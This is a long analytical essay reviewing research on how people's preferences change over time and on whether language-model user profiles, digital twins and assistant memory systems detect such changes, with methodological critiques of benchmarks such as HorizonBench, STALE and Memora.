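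Another comparison could use the preferences that a participant didn't pick. Joan might plan her first camping trip and pick six preferences about comfort and the outdoors. If her ratings of spicy food and news programmes moved just as much over the same fortnight, we would have little reason to attribute the changes to the trip. But she may have picked preferences she was less certain about, and her ratings of those could vary more even without the trip.

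The surveys also kept asking about preferences tied to earlier events, so researchers can compare the two weeks around the camping trip with later two-week periods for the same person and items. This would also show whether a change lasted. The 17.5% comes from two ratings two weeks apart, so it includes people who came home exhausted, rated camping a 1, and were back to their usual 4 by the next survey. Those cases shouldn't count as drift, which is defined as lasting change.

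The estimate also comes from an unusual group. Li and colleagues found that 139 of the 160 participants, or 87%, worked in data annotation or AI training. Many such jobs involve rating things on scales, which might make people more consistent than average, or quicker to click through a long survey. All but one of the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and nearly all had a degree. In the panel surveys, younger people's values changed more than older people's, so the rate could be lower in a typical population. The dataset also includes only people who completed all seven surveys, so it may miss those whose lives changed most.

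### Likes and values in the same survey

The 52 items could help show whether people's broad goals are steadier over weeks than their likes and dislikes, a question most of the evidence leaves open. Li and colleagues class 24 of the items as concrete, such as those about spicy food, crowds and hard exercise. They class the other 28 as value-based, including those about seeking recognition, following social norms, being in competitive environments, and making personal sacrifices to help others.

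The paper lists the comparison between value-based and concrete items as something the dataset could support, but gives no results for it. The long panels suggest that the value-based items should show very little lasting change in 13 weeks. The concrete items are harder to predict. Joan might stop liking camping after one wet weekend, yet her liking for spicy food could be as stable as anything else about her.

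People can say how much they like spicy food more easily than how much they like "seeking recognition", so the value-based ratings may vary more even if the underlying values are steadier. Counting how often each kind of rating changes therefore wouldn't show which underlying trait is more stable. With seven surveys, a researcher could estimate each item's reliability and then compare the true stabilities. Even then, the value-based items are narrower than Schwartz's values.

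### Can people foresee their own changes?

An assistant could avoid some of this measurement if people knew in advance how they would change. It could ask Joan how long she will want short answers and delete the note when that time is up. Economists and psychologists have argued that people are bad at such forecasts.

The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin described projection bias in 2003. As Li and colleagues summarise it, people expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones more than they turn out to. Someone who shops while hungry, for example, may buy more than she will want tomorrow. Applied to ratings, the idea looks like this:

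forecast = (1 − α) × future rating + α × current rating

If α is 0, the person forecasts correctly, and if α is 1, she expects no change. Suppose Joan rates camping 2 now and will rate it 6 after a good trip. With an α of 0.5, she would forecast a 4, expecting only half the change.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) made a similar claim about much longer periods in *The End of History Illusion*. They recruited about 19,000 people, most of them through the website of a French television show. Some filled in a short personality questionnaire as they would have answered it ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer it ten years later. They then compared the changes that 18-year-olds predicted with the changes that 28-year-olds remembered, and so on up to ages 58 and 68, because both groups in each pair were describing the same decade of life.

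Quoidbach and colleagues found that young, middle-aged and older people all remembered having changed a lot but expected to change relatively little. The same pattern held for values and for favourites such as music and food. People would also overpay for future chances to enjoy their current favourites. The researchers concluded that people think they have finally become who they will be for the rest of their lives.

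Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the argument relies on people's memories of their past selves instead of data on actual change. If 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 18, the same gap would appear even if the 18-year-olds' forecasts were perfect. The questions about favourites may be less affected, since people probably remember which band was their favourite better than how conscientious they were.

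The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which doesn't depend on memory. Suppose Joan rates the importance of security as 5 out of 7 and thinks it equally likely that she will rate it 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single forecast is 5, so she appears to predict no change, even though she is sure her rating will change by two points. Ellenberg compares this to share prices. Everyone expects a price to move, but nobody can tell which way, so today's price is a reasonable forecast for next month.

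Berreby, a science writer who reported the objection, applies it to favourites. A person can consistently expect to change a great deal and still answer "no" when asked, one at a time, whether her favourite food, music, hobby, friend and holiday will change. In his view, the only experiment that avoids this problem is the one in which people compared how much their personality had changed with how much they thought it would. That leaves some evidence for the illusion, but much less than one would expect from the number of participants.

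### Testing the forecasts

The 13-week dataset avoids the problem of memory because the same people forecast their ratings and later gave them. At the first survey they forecast their ratings at two-week intervals up to twelve weeks ahead, and they made new forecasts at later surveys. Li and colleagues point out that this allows a direct test of projection bias, under which the forecasts should be flatter than the later ratings, but they don't report the result.

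Flat forecasts alone would not be enough to show bias. As Ellenberg points out, even a perfectly unbiased forecaster can't predict which way her rating will fluctuate, so her forecasts will vary less than her ratings. Noise in the answers makes the ratings vary even more.

A better analysis would start from the cases in which people forecast a change. If a group expects its ratings to rise by one point and its forecasts are unbiased, the ratings will rise by one point on average, because the unpredictable ups and downs cancel out. If the ratings rise by two points on average, the group foresaw only half of the change, and α is 0.5. Errors in the starting rating could hide the bias, though. If Joan ticks a 3 by mistake and forecasts her usual 5, she will seem to have predicted a rise of two points perfectly. Averaging her earlier ratings would give a safer starting point.

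Participants may also have learned from the surveys to be consistent. From the third survey on, they could explain why a rating differed from an earlier forecast by two points or more. These explanations are valuable because the kidney studies have nothing like them for individual answers. But participants who knew they might have to explain a large difference had a reason to keep their ratings close to their forecasts.

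Twelve weeks is also very short compared with the ten years in the original experiments. If people's preferences hardly change in twelve weeks, they have little change to underestimate, so a failure to find projection bias would not show that Joan can foresee what she will want in a year.

Ellenberg's objection matters for an assistant that asks users which of its notes will go out of date. Suppose it has ten notes about Joan, and each has an 80% chance of still being right next year. If the assistant asks about each note separately, Joan should say that it will still be right, all ten times. If it asks how many of the ten will be wrong, she should say two. Both answers are correct, but an assistant that asked only the first question would keep every note permanently.

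## Whether a user model built once still fits the person later

Researchers can build a user model and test it on the same person later, instead of asking people which parts of a profile will go out of date. A few teams have done this with language models, waiting between two weeks and two years.

### Trained on ratings from two years ago

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the answers for a dataset called PRISM. They also wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to try models trained on the old ratings. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

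- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the same one after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The personal model had training on the same ratings, plus a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each person.
- The prompted model had no extra training, but its prompt included text about the participant. For some people this was only their age, gender and similar facts, and for others it also included a summary of their preferences.

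The personal model doesn't need a separate copy for each user. It has a bank of shared components, V1 to VK, and training finds how much of each to use for Joan:

Joan's vector = w1 × V1 + w2 × V2 + … + wK × VK

The result takes up the space of ten tokens (roughly, words) in front of Joan's prompt, but it doesn't spell out actual words. Training adjusts the components together with everyone's weights and the model, to make the answers each person preferred more likely than the ones they rejected. When Joan came back in 2025, her vector was still based entirely on her 2023 ratings.

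| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the base model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Two-year-old ratings were clearly still useful, but about three quarters of the gain came from pooling them. Individual data added only about 1.5 points out of 100, and its advantage in first choices was borderline statistically significant.

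Even the 1.5 points may not come from fitting the model to the individual. The personal model was also trained somewhat differently, and nobody tested it with another person's vector. If Joan had liked it just as much with Karl's vector, that would have shown that her own ratings made no difference.

### Why was the personal gain so small?

Drift is one of several possible explanations. If Joan's tastes changed between 2023 and 2025, her vector would fit her old tastes better than her new ones.

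People may mostly like the same things. Participants rated specific answers higher and, to a lesser extent, flattering ones. Both kinds of training made the model's answers more specific and more flattering. The pooled model may also be partly personalized already, because people ask about different things. A model can learn what people who ask about religion tend to like without any information about who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this would work especially well if participants came back with the same topics and style as before.

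The training data were also limited. PRISM has about 46 ratings per person, each for an answer that a model was instructed to keep under 50 words. Finally, a model with 8 billion parameters may be too small to make much use of a personal vector.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants tried the models only once, two years after the ratings. All of them predict a small personal gain at that point, but only drift predicts that the gain was larger in 2023. The kidney study, by contrast, could track prediction errors from the end of training onwards. A direct test would train new vectors on ratings from 2025, using the same number per person, and compare them with the old ones on fresh conversations. Drift would be the likely cause if the new vectors added five points where the old ones add 1.5, and an unlikely one if the new vectors also added 1.5.

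When the model was prompted with a summary of the person's old preferences, its answers were rated 59 on average, about the same as the base model's. With only demographic facts in the prompt, they were rated 52. The summaries may have helped so little because they were out of date. But the prompted model also gave the shortest answers, and people preferred longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely to be someone's favourite.

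### Do people still agree with what they wrote?

Participants also saw the statement they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their experience with AI had changed far more, with the share who used language models every day rising from 5.3% to 32.3%.

The 92% probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because people had their own words in front of them and only had to approve them. When they had the option to edit the statement, 46.8% did. The average edit inserted, deleted or replaced 121 characters. Kirk and colleagues call this small, but 121 characters is about one sentence, and the original statements were only two to five sentences long. A stricter test would have had people write a new statement before they saw the old one.

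Across the group, only one theme, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%. Like the average scores in the panel surveys, these totals can hide people who changed in opposite directions.

The study also measured participants' self-consistency, but only within one sitting, not over the two years. After each set of conversations, participants ranked the four models and rated them from 0 to 100. The model with the highest rating was also ranked first 68.8% of the time, so in nearly a third of cases people named two different favourites. Noise like this pulls each model's share of first choices towards 25%, which could make the personal model's advantage in those choices look smaller than it was, but it shouldn't shrink the average difference in ratings.

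### Dividing by the person's own consistency

People don't always agree with themselves, which affects how accurate we can expect a user model to be. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by asking 1,052 Americans the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Before the first round, an AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life, work, health and politics. In the latest version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a person said and predicts their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, without seeing their actual answers to those questions.

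Suppose Joan answers 100 questions in June and repeats 80 of those answers two weeks later. A simulation of her gives the same answer she gave in June on 72 questions. Counting all 28 misses against the simulation seems harsh when Joan herself changed 20 answers. Normalised accuracy therefore divides the simulation's 72 matches by Joan's 80, which gives 0.90.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
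|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | about 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

A score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer can score about 0.75 without any knowledge of Joan. The best of these simulations closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency.

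It also matters which questions the simulation gets right. According to Park and colleagues, participants stated or implied in their interviews the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. The interviews were little help in predicting choices with real money at stake. In games about sharing and trust, the interview simulations' choices correlated with participants' at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.44 between the participants' own two rounds.

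Bullet-point summaries of the interviews gave an accuracy of 68.7%, almost as good as the full transcripts. But the test covered only two weeks, so it can't show whether a summary that leaves out people's reasons, as the note about Joan's short answers did, still works once their circumstances change.

### What the division hides

A good simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own. Suppose Joan has a usual answer to every yes/no question and gives it 90% of the time. If she answers the same question twice, her answers will agree when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A simulation that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10. The ratio could not exceed 1 if Joan answered some questions by tossing a coin and always gave the same answer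 to each of the others. Without knowing how inconsistency is spread over the questions, we can't tell how much a simulation that scores 0.92 could improve.

Correlations have a similar problem, and there the correction is well known. On questions with ordered answers, the best simulation correlated at 0.64 with the participants, whose own two rounds correlated at 0.76. Dividing gives 0.84. But the 0.76 compares two noisy sets of human answers, while the 0.64 compares one noisy set with a simulation that hardly varies. Spearman's correction allows for this by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. With a reliability of 0.98 for the simulation, it gives

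0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74

That is the figure Park and colleagues report, and it is a good deal less flattering than 0.84.

Both methods treat all of a person's inconsistency as unreliability, so neither separates noise from real change. Suppose Joan and Karl each repeat 80 of 100 yes/no answers, and each has a simulation that matched 72 of the June answers. Both simulations score 0.90 (72/80), even though Joan's 20 reversals were slips and passing moods and all of Karl's were lasting changes of mind.

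In the next survey, Joan's simulation should again match about 72 answers, but Karl's may not. If it had matched 14 of the 20 answers that he then reversed, it now gets those 14 wrong and the other six right, so its total falls to 64. Only Karl's simulation needs newer data, but the normalised score doesn't show this.

Most of the inconsistency over two weeks is probably noise. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their questions with Hout and Hastings's reliability estimates from the General Social Survey panels. Questions with low reliability in the panels tended to get inconsistent answers over the two weeks, with a correlation of 0.68 across questions. Heise's formula had already removed lasting change from the panel estimates, so this correlation is hard to explain unless much of the two-week inconsistency is also noise. But a developer who used the same division after a year would have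 less reason to assume this. Over a longer gap, real change lowers the person's consistency more, and dividing by a lower consistency makes an old user model look better.

### Simulations that don't waver

When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations of 200 participants a second time, the two runs gave the same answer to 96% of the survey questions. The participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. The gap was wider on personality questions, where the simulations repeated 92% of their answers and the participants 58%.

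If the aim is to predict Joan's next answer, always giving her usual one is the best strategy. It becomes a problem when someone takes the simulation's consistency as a sign that Joan is sure of her answer. Even if a simulated Joan answered the same question the same way ten times, that wouldn't show whether the real Joan is sure.

Self-agreement also depends heavily on the language model. With the older GPT-4o, simulations gave the same answer twice 79% of the time, and the participants in that comparison did so 81% of the time. But the simulations and the participants may have changed their answers on different questions, so the similar rates don't show that GPT-4o captured people's uncertainty.

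For the same reason, running a simulation again next year can't replace asking Joan again. Both runs would start from the same interview, and nothing would have happened to the simulated Joan in the meantime. The simulated values would seem very stable, whatever the real Joan had been through.

### Close to the average, far from the person

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for building "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person. It holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, asked over three waves in early 2025. A fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions, mostly decision puzzles and choices about whether to buy a product at a given price. People reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy.

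That looks almost identical to the 79.5% in the interview study, but the two measures differ. Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses. If Joan answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and later answers 6, she is off by one step out of a possible six, so her accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 83%. In the interview study, her second answer would count as a miss.

Partial credit also makes it easy for a twin to score well. In a follow-up, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring and the news. They compared each person's answers with those of several simulations:

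| What the simulation had | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using hundreds of answers per person improved accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. A simulation can score well on accuracy by predicting close to the average, since few people are very far from it. The personal data did improve the correlation, which measures how well the simulation distinguishes between people, but the correlation was still weak.

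Noise in people's answers can't explain a correlation that low. Even if two rounds of human answers correlated at only 0.5, a perfect twin would reach √0.5, or about 0.71. Drift also seems unlikely to explain it, because most attitudes changed slowly in the panel surveys. The twins more likely failed because the old answers contained little information about the new questions, or because the language model couldn't use what they did contain.

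PRISM-X found the same difference between predicting groups and predicting individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's 2023 profile. When GPT-4o read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked the models, its overall ranking across all participants was close to the human one. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It also put the first model listed in top place more than twice as often as the last, although the order was random.

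The distinction is central to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), in which Wang, Hunt and colleagues ask how many fewer people a researcher could survey with the help of twins. They point out that shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would not change the average or the size of an experimental effect. The twins would look just as realistic as a group, but Joan's twin might now have Karl's answers. Conversely, every twin can score a point too high while the twins still rank people correctly, in which case a few human answers are enough to correct them.

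If twins' predictions correlate with people's answers at r, they can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most r². With a correlation of 0.20, that is 4%, so a survey that needs 1,000 people would still need about 960, even with free predictions for everyone else. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500, added one on political attitudes, and found that newer models and richer personal data did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

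The purpose of a user model is to capture how a person differs from others. An assistant can match the average user perfectly without Joan's profile, but it can't detect whether her values have changed, because it didn't capture what set her apart.

### When nobody can ask again

Most systems could check an old profile with the user, but doctors can't do that with a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. Bioethicists have proposed patient preference predictors for such cases, programs that would estimate from personal data which treatment the patient would want.

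Suppose Joan once ticked a box to say that she would refuse a ventilator. Years later she is unconscious, and a simulation built from her messages predicts that she would accept one. Leaving aside the form's legal force, the better guide to her wishes depends on why people's answers to such questions vary. If the variation is mostly noise, the form is a single noisy answer, and a prediction that draws on hundreds of messages could be closer to her settled view. If people change their minds, it matters more which source is the most recent. A normalised accuracy of 0.92 would be compatible with either case.

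Developers could test such a predictor only on patients who can still answer. They would need to ask the same people several times, including before and after a change in their health, and score the predictor against both their latest answers and those they gave when its data were collected. Health matters because it can change what the question means to the patient. When Joan ticked the box, she was imagining life on a ventilator, and someone who has already spent a week on one may answer differently even if her values are the same.

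## Whether language models notice that a user has changed

Most users, unlike an unconscious patient, could tell their assistant that their wishes have changed, but they often won't think to. Suppose Joan mentions her new office job while asking for help choosing a desk lamp. She doesn't say how long she now wants answers to be, because she has forgotten that the assistant saved a note about it when she worked in sales.

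To serve her well, the assistant has to recall her old request for short answers without reasons and infer that her reason for making it disappeared when she left sales.

### Six months of invented conversations

Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to tell failures of recall from failures of inference. Real chat logs don't record when a preference changed or why, so the team had language models invent users whose preferences were known at every point. The test works like this:

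1. The software gives each simulated user a profile and a set of preferences, with links between related ones. A change of diet, for example, can affect the choice of restaurants.
2. Life events happen to the user. Each has a 15% chance of changing preferences, a rate based on the team's 13-week survey of real people. A change replaces two to five linked preferences with clearly different ones, and the software records the event that caused it.
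3. Language models write about 160 conversations per user, spread over six months. A short one mentions the life event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations may or may not reveal them.
4. At least 30 days after a preference last came up, the user asks for something it affects. The model under test reads the history, about 163,000 tokens on average, and picks the best of five replies. Each reply suits a different preference. If the user's preference has changed since she expressed it, one of the replies suits the old one.
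5. Five language models try the question without the full history, and the team keeps it only if all five get it wrong.

In the published example, Mei Ling Chen, an invented restaurant owner, asks for comfort after a breakup in September. She wants someone to listen and not lecture, and she enjoys the calming stories the assistant tells her. The software records storytelling as her preferred form of emotional support. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award. By November, the software has changed the recorded preference to step-by-step plans.

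In December, she is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for a confidence boost. One reply is an inspiring story, which suits her old preference. The correct reply gives her three steps for the debate. The others offer reflective questions, quick tips and a suggestion to breathe together for a moment.

The example also shows a weakness of the test. A real Mei Ling might want stories after a breakup and a plan before a debate at any time of year. What she wants would then depend on the situation, and her preferences would not have changed. It is also hard to see why someone who wants three steps would be disappointed by a list of quick tips.

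### What 25 models chose

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep answering with preferences that users no longer hold.

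The low scores come partly from the filter. If the five filtering models had guessed independently, about a third of the questions would have passed (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Only 9.4% did, so the right reply must often have looked best even without the history. The filter removed those questions and kept the ones where the right reply looks wrong to someone who doesn't know the user. This can push a model's score below chance, and may be why GPT-5 scored 13.5% while the older GPT-4o scored 24.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7% on a set of questions with a looser filter, which required only three of the five models to fail. Neither of its scores estimates how often it would be right with real users.

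The gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences is also small compared with the models' other problems. They answered only 27.9% of the questions about unchanged preferences correctly. If they had done equally well on changed preferences, they would still have gotten more than 70% of the test wrong.

The 29.2% figure depends heavily on which language model wrote the questions. Outdated replies made up 38.2% of the errors on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two wrote 77% of the questions, so on most of the benchmark, models that answered wrongly chose the outdated reply about as often as they would by chance.

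The rate at which models would pick the outdated reply by chance is hard to determine. That reply suits something the software once treated as natural for this user, so it may look more plausible than the other wrong replies even to a model with no information about her. Giving the 25 models the same questions without the histories would show how often they choose it without that information.

Outdated replies made up a larger share of the errors in two variants of the test: 54.3% with the looser filter, and 47.7% when the question came within two weeks of the user's last mention of the preference. Those figures would be hard to attribute to chance. But a failure rate that ranges from 25% to 54% depends heavily on how the questions were written and selected, so we can't infer from it how common the failure is.

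### One sentence about the change

A smaller experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences in three versions. The first included the full history. The second included only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that later revealed the new preference. The third added one sentence in which the user stated the change outright.

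| What the model read | Astra: correct | Astra: outdated reply | Argon: correct | Argon: outdated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens to 5,300, but neither model did any better, so the irrelevant text wasn't why they failed. The added sentence then raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. With only the relevant conversations, each model gave the outdated reply in over half of its errors (38.0 out of 73.0 for Astra, for example), which is a much clearer sign that the models failed to update than the 29.2% figure.

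The team also used 195 of the questions to test whether adding just any sentence would help. A remark about clearing out an email inbox made no difference to Astra's score, while a paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it raised the score by 16.9 points. Astra's gain therefore seems to come from learning about the change. The evidence is weaker for Argon, whose score rose 4.6 points with the inbox remark and only 6.7 with the paraphrase.

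Astra still got half of the questions wrong after the user had told it what she now preferred. When given single replies and asked to name the preference each one suited, it was right 81.6% of the time, so misreading the replies can't explain all of those errors. Astra may have chosen replies that seemed to suit the moment better than the official answer. A person might do the same when Mei Ling asks for a boost of confidence and the official answer is a three-step plan.

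### Could anyone have known?

Missing a change counts as a model's error only if the story implies the change, so Li and colleagues tested whether people could infer it. For 60 of the questions, they showed three people the user's old preference and what she had said about the life event, and asked which of five preferences described her afterwards. At least two of the three picked the intended preference on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70%.

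So a reader who knows where to look can infer most of the changes from the events. The models had a harder task, because nobody pointed out the event or told them which preference it might affect. The official answer may be wrong for about one question in eight, but that doesn't explain the models' low scores. Even on the 42 questions where all three people agreed with the official answer, the 25 models averaged only 29.9%.

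I would worry more about how often the preferences change. In the benchmark, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed, but in the survey of real people, large changes followed only 17.5% of events. An assistant that assumed a change after every new job or illness could do well on HorizonBench and annoy most of its users. It might be sensible to ask Joan whether she still wants short answers, but none of the five replies is such a question.

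Most of the preferences in HorizonBench are very different from values. Its conversation topics were chosen to match how people use companion chatbots, so about three quarters of the topics are emotional support, joint storytelling or romance. HorizonBench doesn't test whether a model that misses Mei Ling's new liking for step-by-step plans would be better or worse at noticing that a user has come to care less about tradition.

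### Why search and notes didn't help

Many assistants search the history for relevant passages or keep notes instead of rereading all of it for each question. Li and colleagues tested five models with several search methods that each picked out ten turns of conversation, and every method lowered the accuracy of all five. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%.

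These search methods look for text that resembles the question. When Joan asks the assistant to summarise a contract, her old request for short summaries resembles the question, but her remark about a new job and a desk lamp does not. In HorizonBench, a keyword search found the conversation about the life event no more often than a random draw of turns would have.

With Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations as they arrive, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, about the same as when it read the full history. Astra and Argon also wrote up to 400 words of notes from the relevant conversations, with an instruction to record any preference that had changed and why. When they answered from these notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, worse than when they read the conversations. A model that doesn't recognise that the new job matters can't record it as a change, and if its notes omit the job,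 it can't use that information when it answers.

### Memories that circumstances overturn

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with facts about users' lives. In each of its 400 scenarios, the user later says something that makes an earlier memory out of date without directly contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, the assistant has to connect two different facts. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg and later asks for help planning the week's commute.

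The team asked about each scenario in three ways: whether the old memory still holds, a request that takes the old memory for granted (such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides daily), and an ordinary request that mentions neither remark. These are the scores, averaged over both kinds of scenario:

| System | Does the memory still hold? | Request that assumes it does | Ordinary request |
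|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing systems, at 55.2% overall. It usually identified outdated memories when asked, but it was less likely to act on that information, and it rarely objected when a request assumed the memories were still true.

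The requests in the middle column are a questionable test. If someone asks for a maintenance plan because she cycles every day, her statement is newer than anything the assistant has inferred about her leg, and she should know whether it is true. Without that column, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 71.8%.

The memory system LightMem rarely updated outdated memories, even when it retrieved them. For each piece of new information, it retrieved the three most closely related memories. These included the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated memories as needing an update. It then kept the old and new information side by side. When requests assumed the old information was still true, 99% of the answers failed even when LightMem had found the new information.

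When the user says something new, the team's own prototype, CUPMem, looks for stored memories that the new information could affect, including those about other areas of life. It then keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks it as uncertain. The language model relies only on memories that are still active. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

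But much of that lead comes from the questionable column. Without it, CUPMem averages 63.8%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro but still remarkable for a small model from 2024. The prototype also had an easier task than the note-takers in HorizonBench, because a broken leg rules out cycling to work, whereas a heritage award at most makes it more likely that someone wants step-by-step plans.

The broken leg also shows why deleting an outdated memory can be a mistake. The user probably likes cycling as much as ever and will want to hear about bikes again in a few months. Stigler and Becker would say that her circumstances have changed rather than her tastes. An assistant should keep the memory but stop using it for now.

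### When the user does say so

One might expect fewer mistakes when users announce their changes. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten people who add, update and withdraw information over a week, a month or three months. Their benchmark, Memora, gives credit for using current facts and takes some away for repeating outdated ones:

score = share of current facts included − w × share of outdated facts repeated

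Here w is the fraction of checked facts that are outdated, and a score can't fall below zero. Suppose a good answer to Joan would use three current facts and avoid one outdated fact. An assistant that mentions two of the three and repeats the outdated one scores 2/3 − 1/4 = 0.42, compared with 0.67 on an ordinary memory test.

As the conversation histories grew from a week to three months, the penalty for outdated facts rose from about 12% to about 29% of the points that the study's six memory systems earned for current facts. The penalty for plain language models shrank over the same range, but only because the longer histories were too long for the models to read in full, so they lost many current facts along with the old ones.

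Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 bad recommendations by the memory system that did best on the recommendation task, and traced 16 of them to outdated memories. In one, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 45% to 80%. On the other two tasks, recalling facts and combining them, the errors came mostly or entirely from memories the systems failed to find. Outdated memories therefore seem to do the most harm on tasks that depend most on a user's preferences.

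*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between knowing how a user has changed and applying that knowledge, using an earlier benchmark called PersonaMem. Fifteen models received simulated user histories of up to 60 sessions and chose among four replies, the wrong ones drawing on outdated or irrelevant information. On average, the models were right 72% of the time when recalling why a preference had changed and 62% when retracing how it had changed. They were right only 43% of the time both when acknowledging the user's latest preference in a reply and when recommending something that suited it. The best models scored about 52% overall. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same weakness in Chao and colleagues' scenarios.

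### Preferences that build up

Some changes add detail to a person's earlier preferences instead of replacing them. Joan might first say that she likes hiking, then that she prefers short routes, and later that she wants to avoid crowds. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten users whose preferences appear and become more detailed in this way, across some 800 events. It bases the users on profiles from PRISM, the dataset whose participants Kirk and colleagues tested again after two years. The requests come before the user has revealed any relevant preference, right after she has revealed them all, and again after many conversations about other things. Comparing a system's responses at the last two points shows how much it loses track of her preferences during the unrelated conversations.

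Liu and colleagues report that in PERMA, memory systems identified preferences more precisely than a plain search of the old conversations, and used less text. This seems to contradict HorizonBench, where such systems didn't help. The results probably differ because each new detail in PERMA comes up in a conversation about the preference itself, which gives the systems something to find. They still struggled to keep a consistent picture of the user over time, and when a request involved several areas of her life.

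Developers can build assistants on ready-made memory software, and these products differ in how they store and revise information. According to Liu and colleagues, Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and merges them with what it already holds, Memobase maintains a structured profile of the user, and MemOS lets obsolete facts age out while strengthening relevant ones. Ageing would be a poor way to handle Joan's case, because even a recent note about short answers was out of date on the day she changed jobs. It could also drop a note about a nut allergy, which should stay in force even if it rarely comes up.

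### Invented users

Language models wrote the conversations in all of these benchmarks, and some of the models tested come from the same families. The correct answers are known because the conversations are generated, but the simulated users change only in ways that a language model is likely to write. Uddin and colleagues argue that real users are harder to follow because they contradict themselves and leave things unsaid, so systems that fail with simulated users will also fail with real ones. That is likely for recall but less certain for inference, because real users can also be easier to follow. Many would complain after the second unhelpful answer, but they can't do so in a simulated history that ends in a multiple-choice question.

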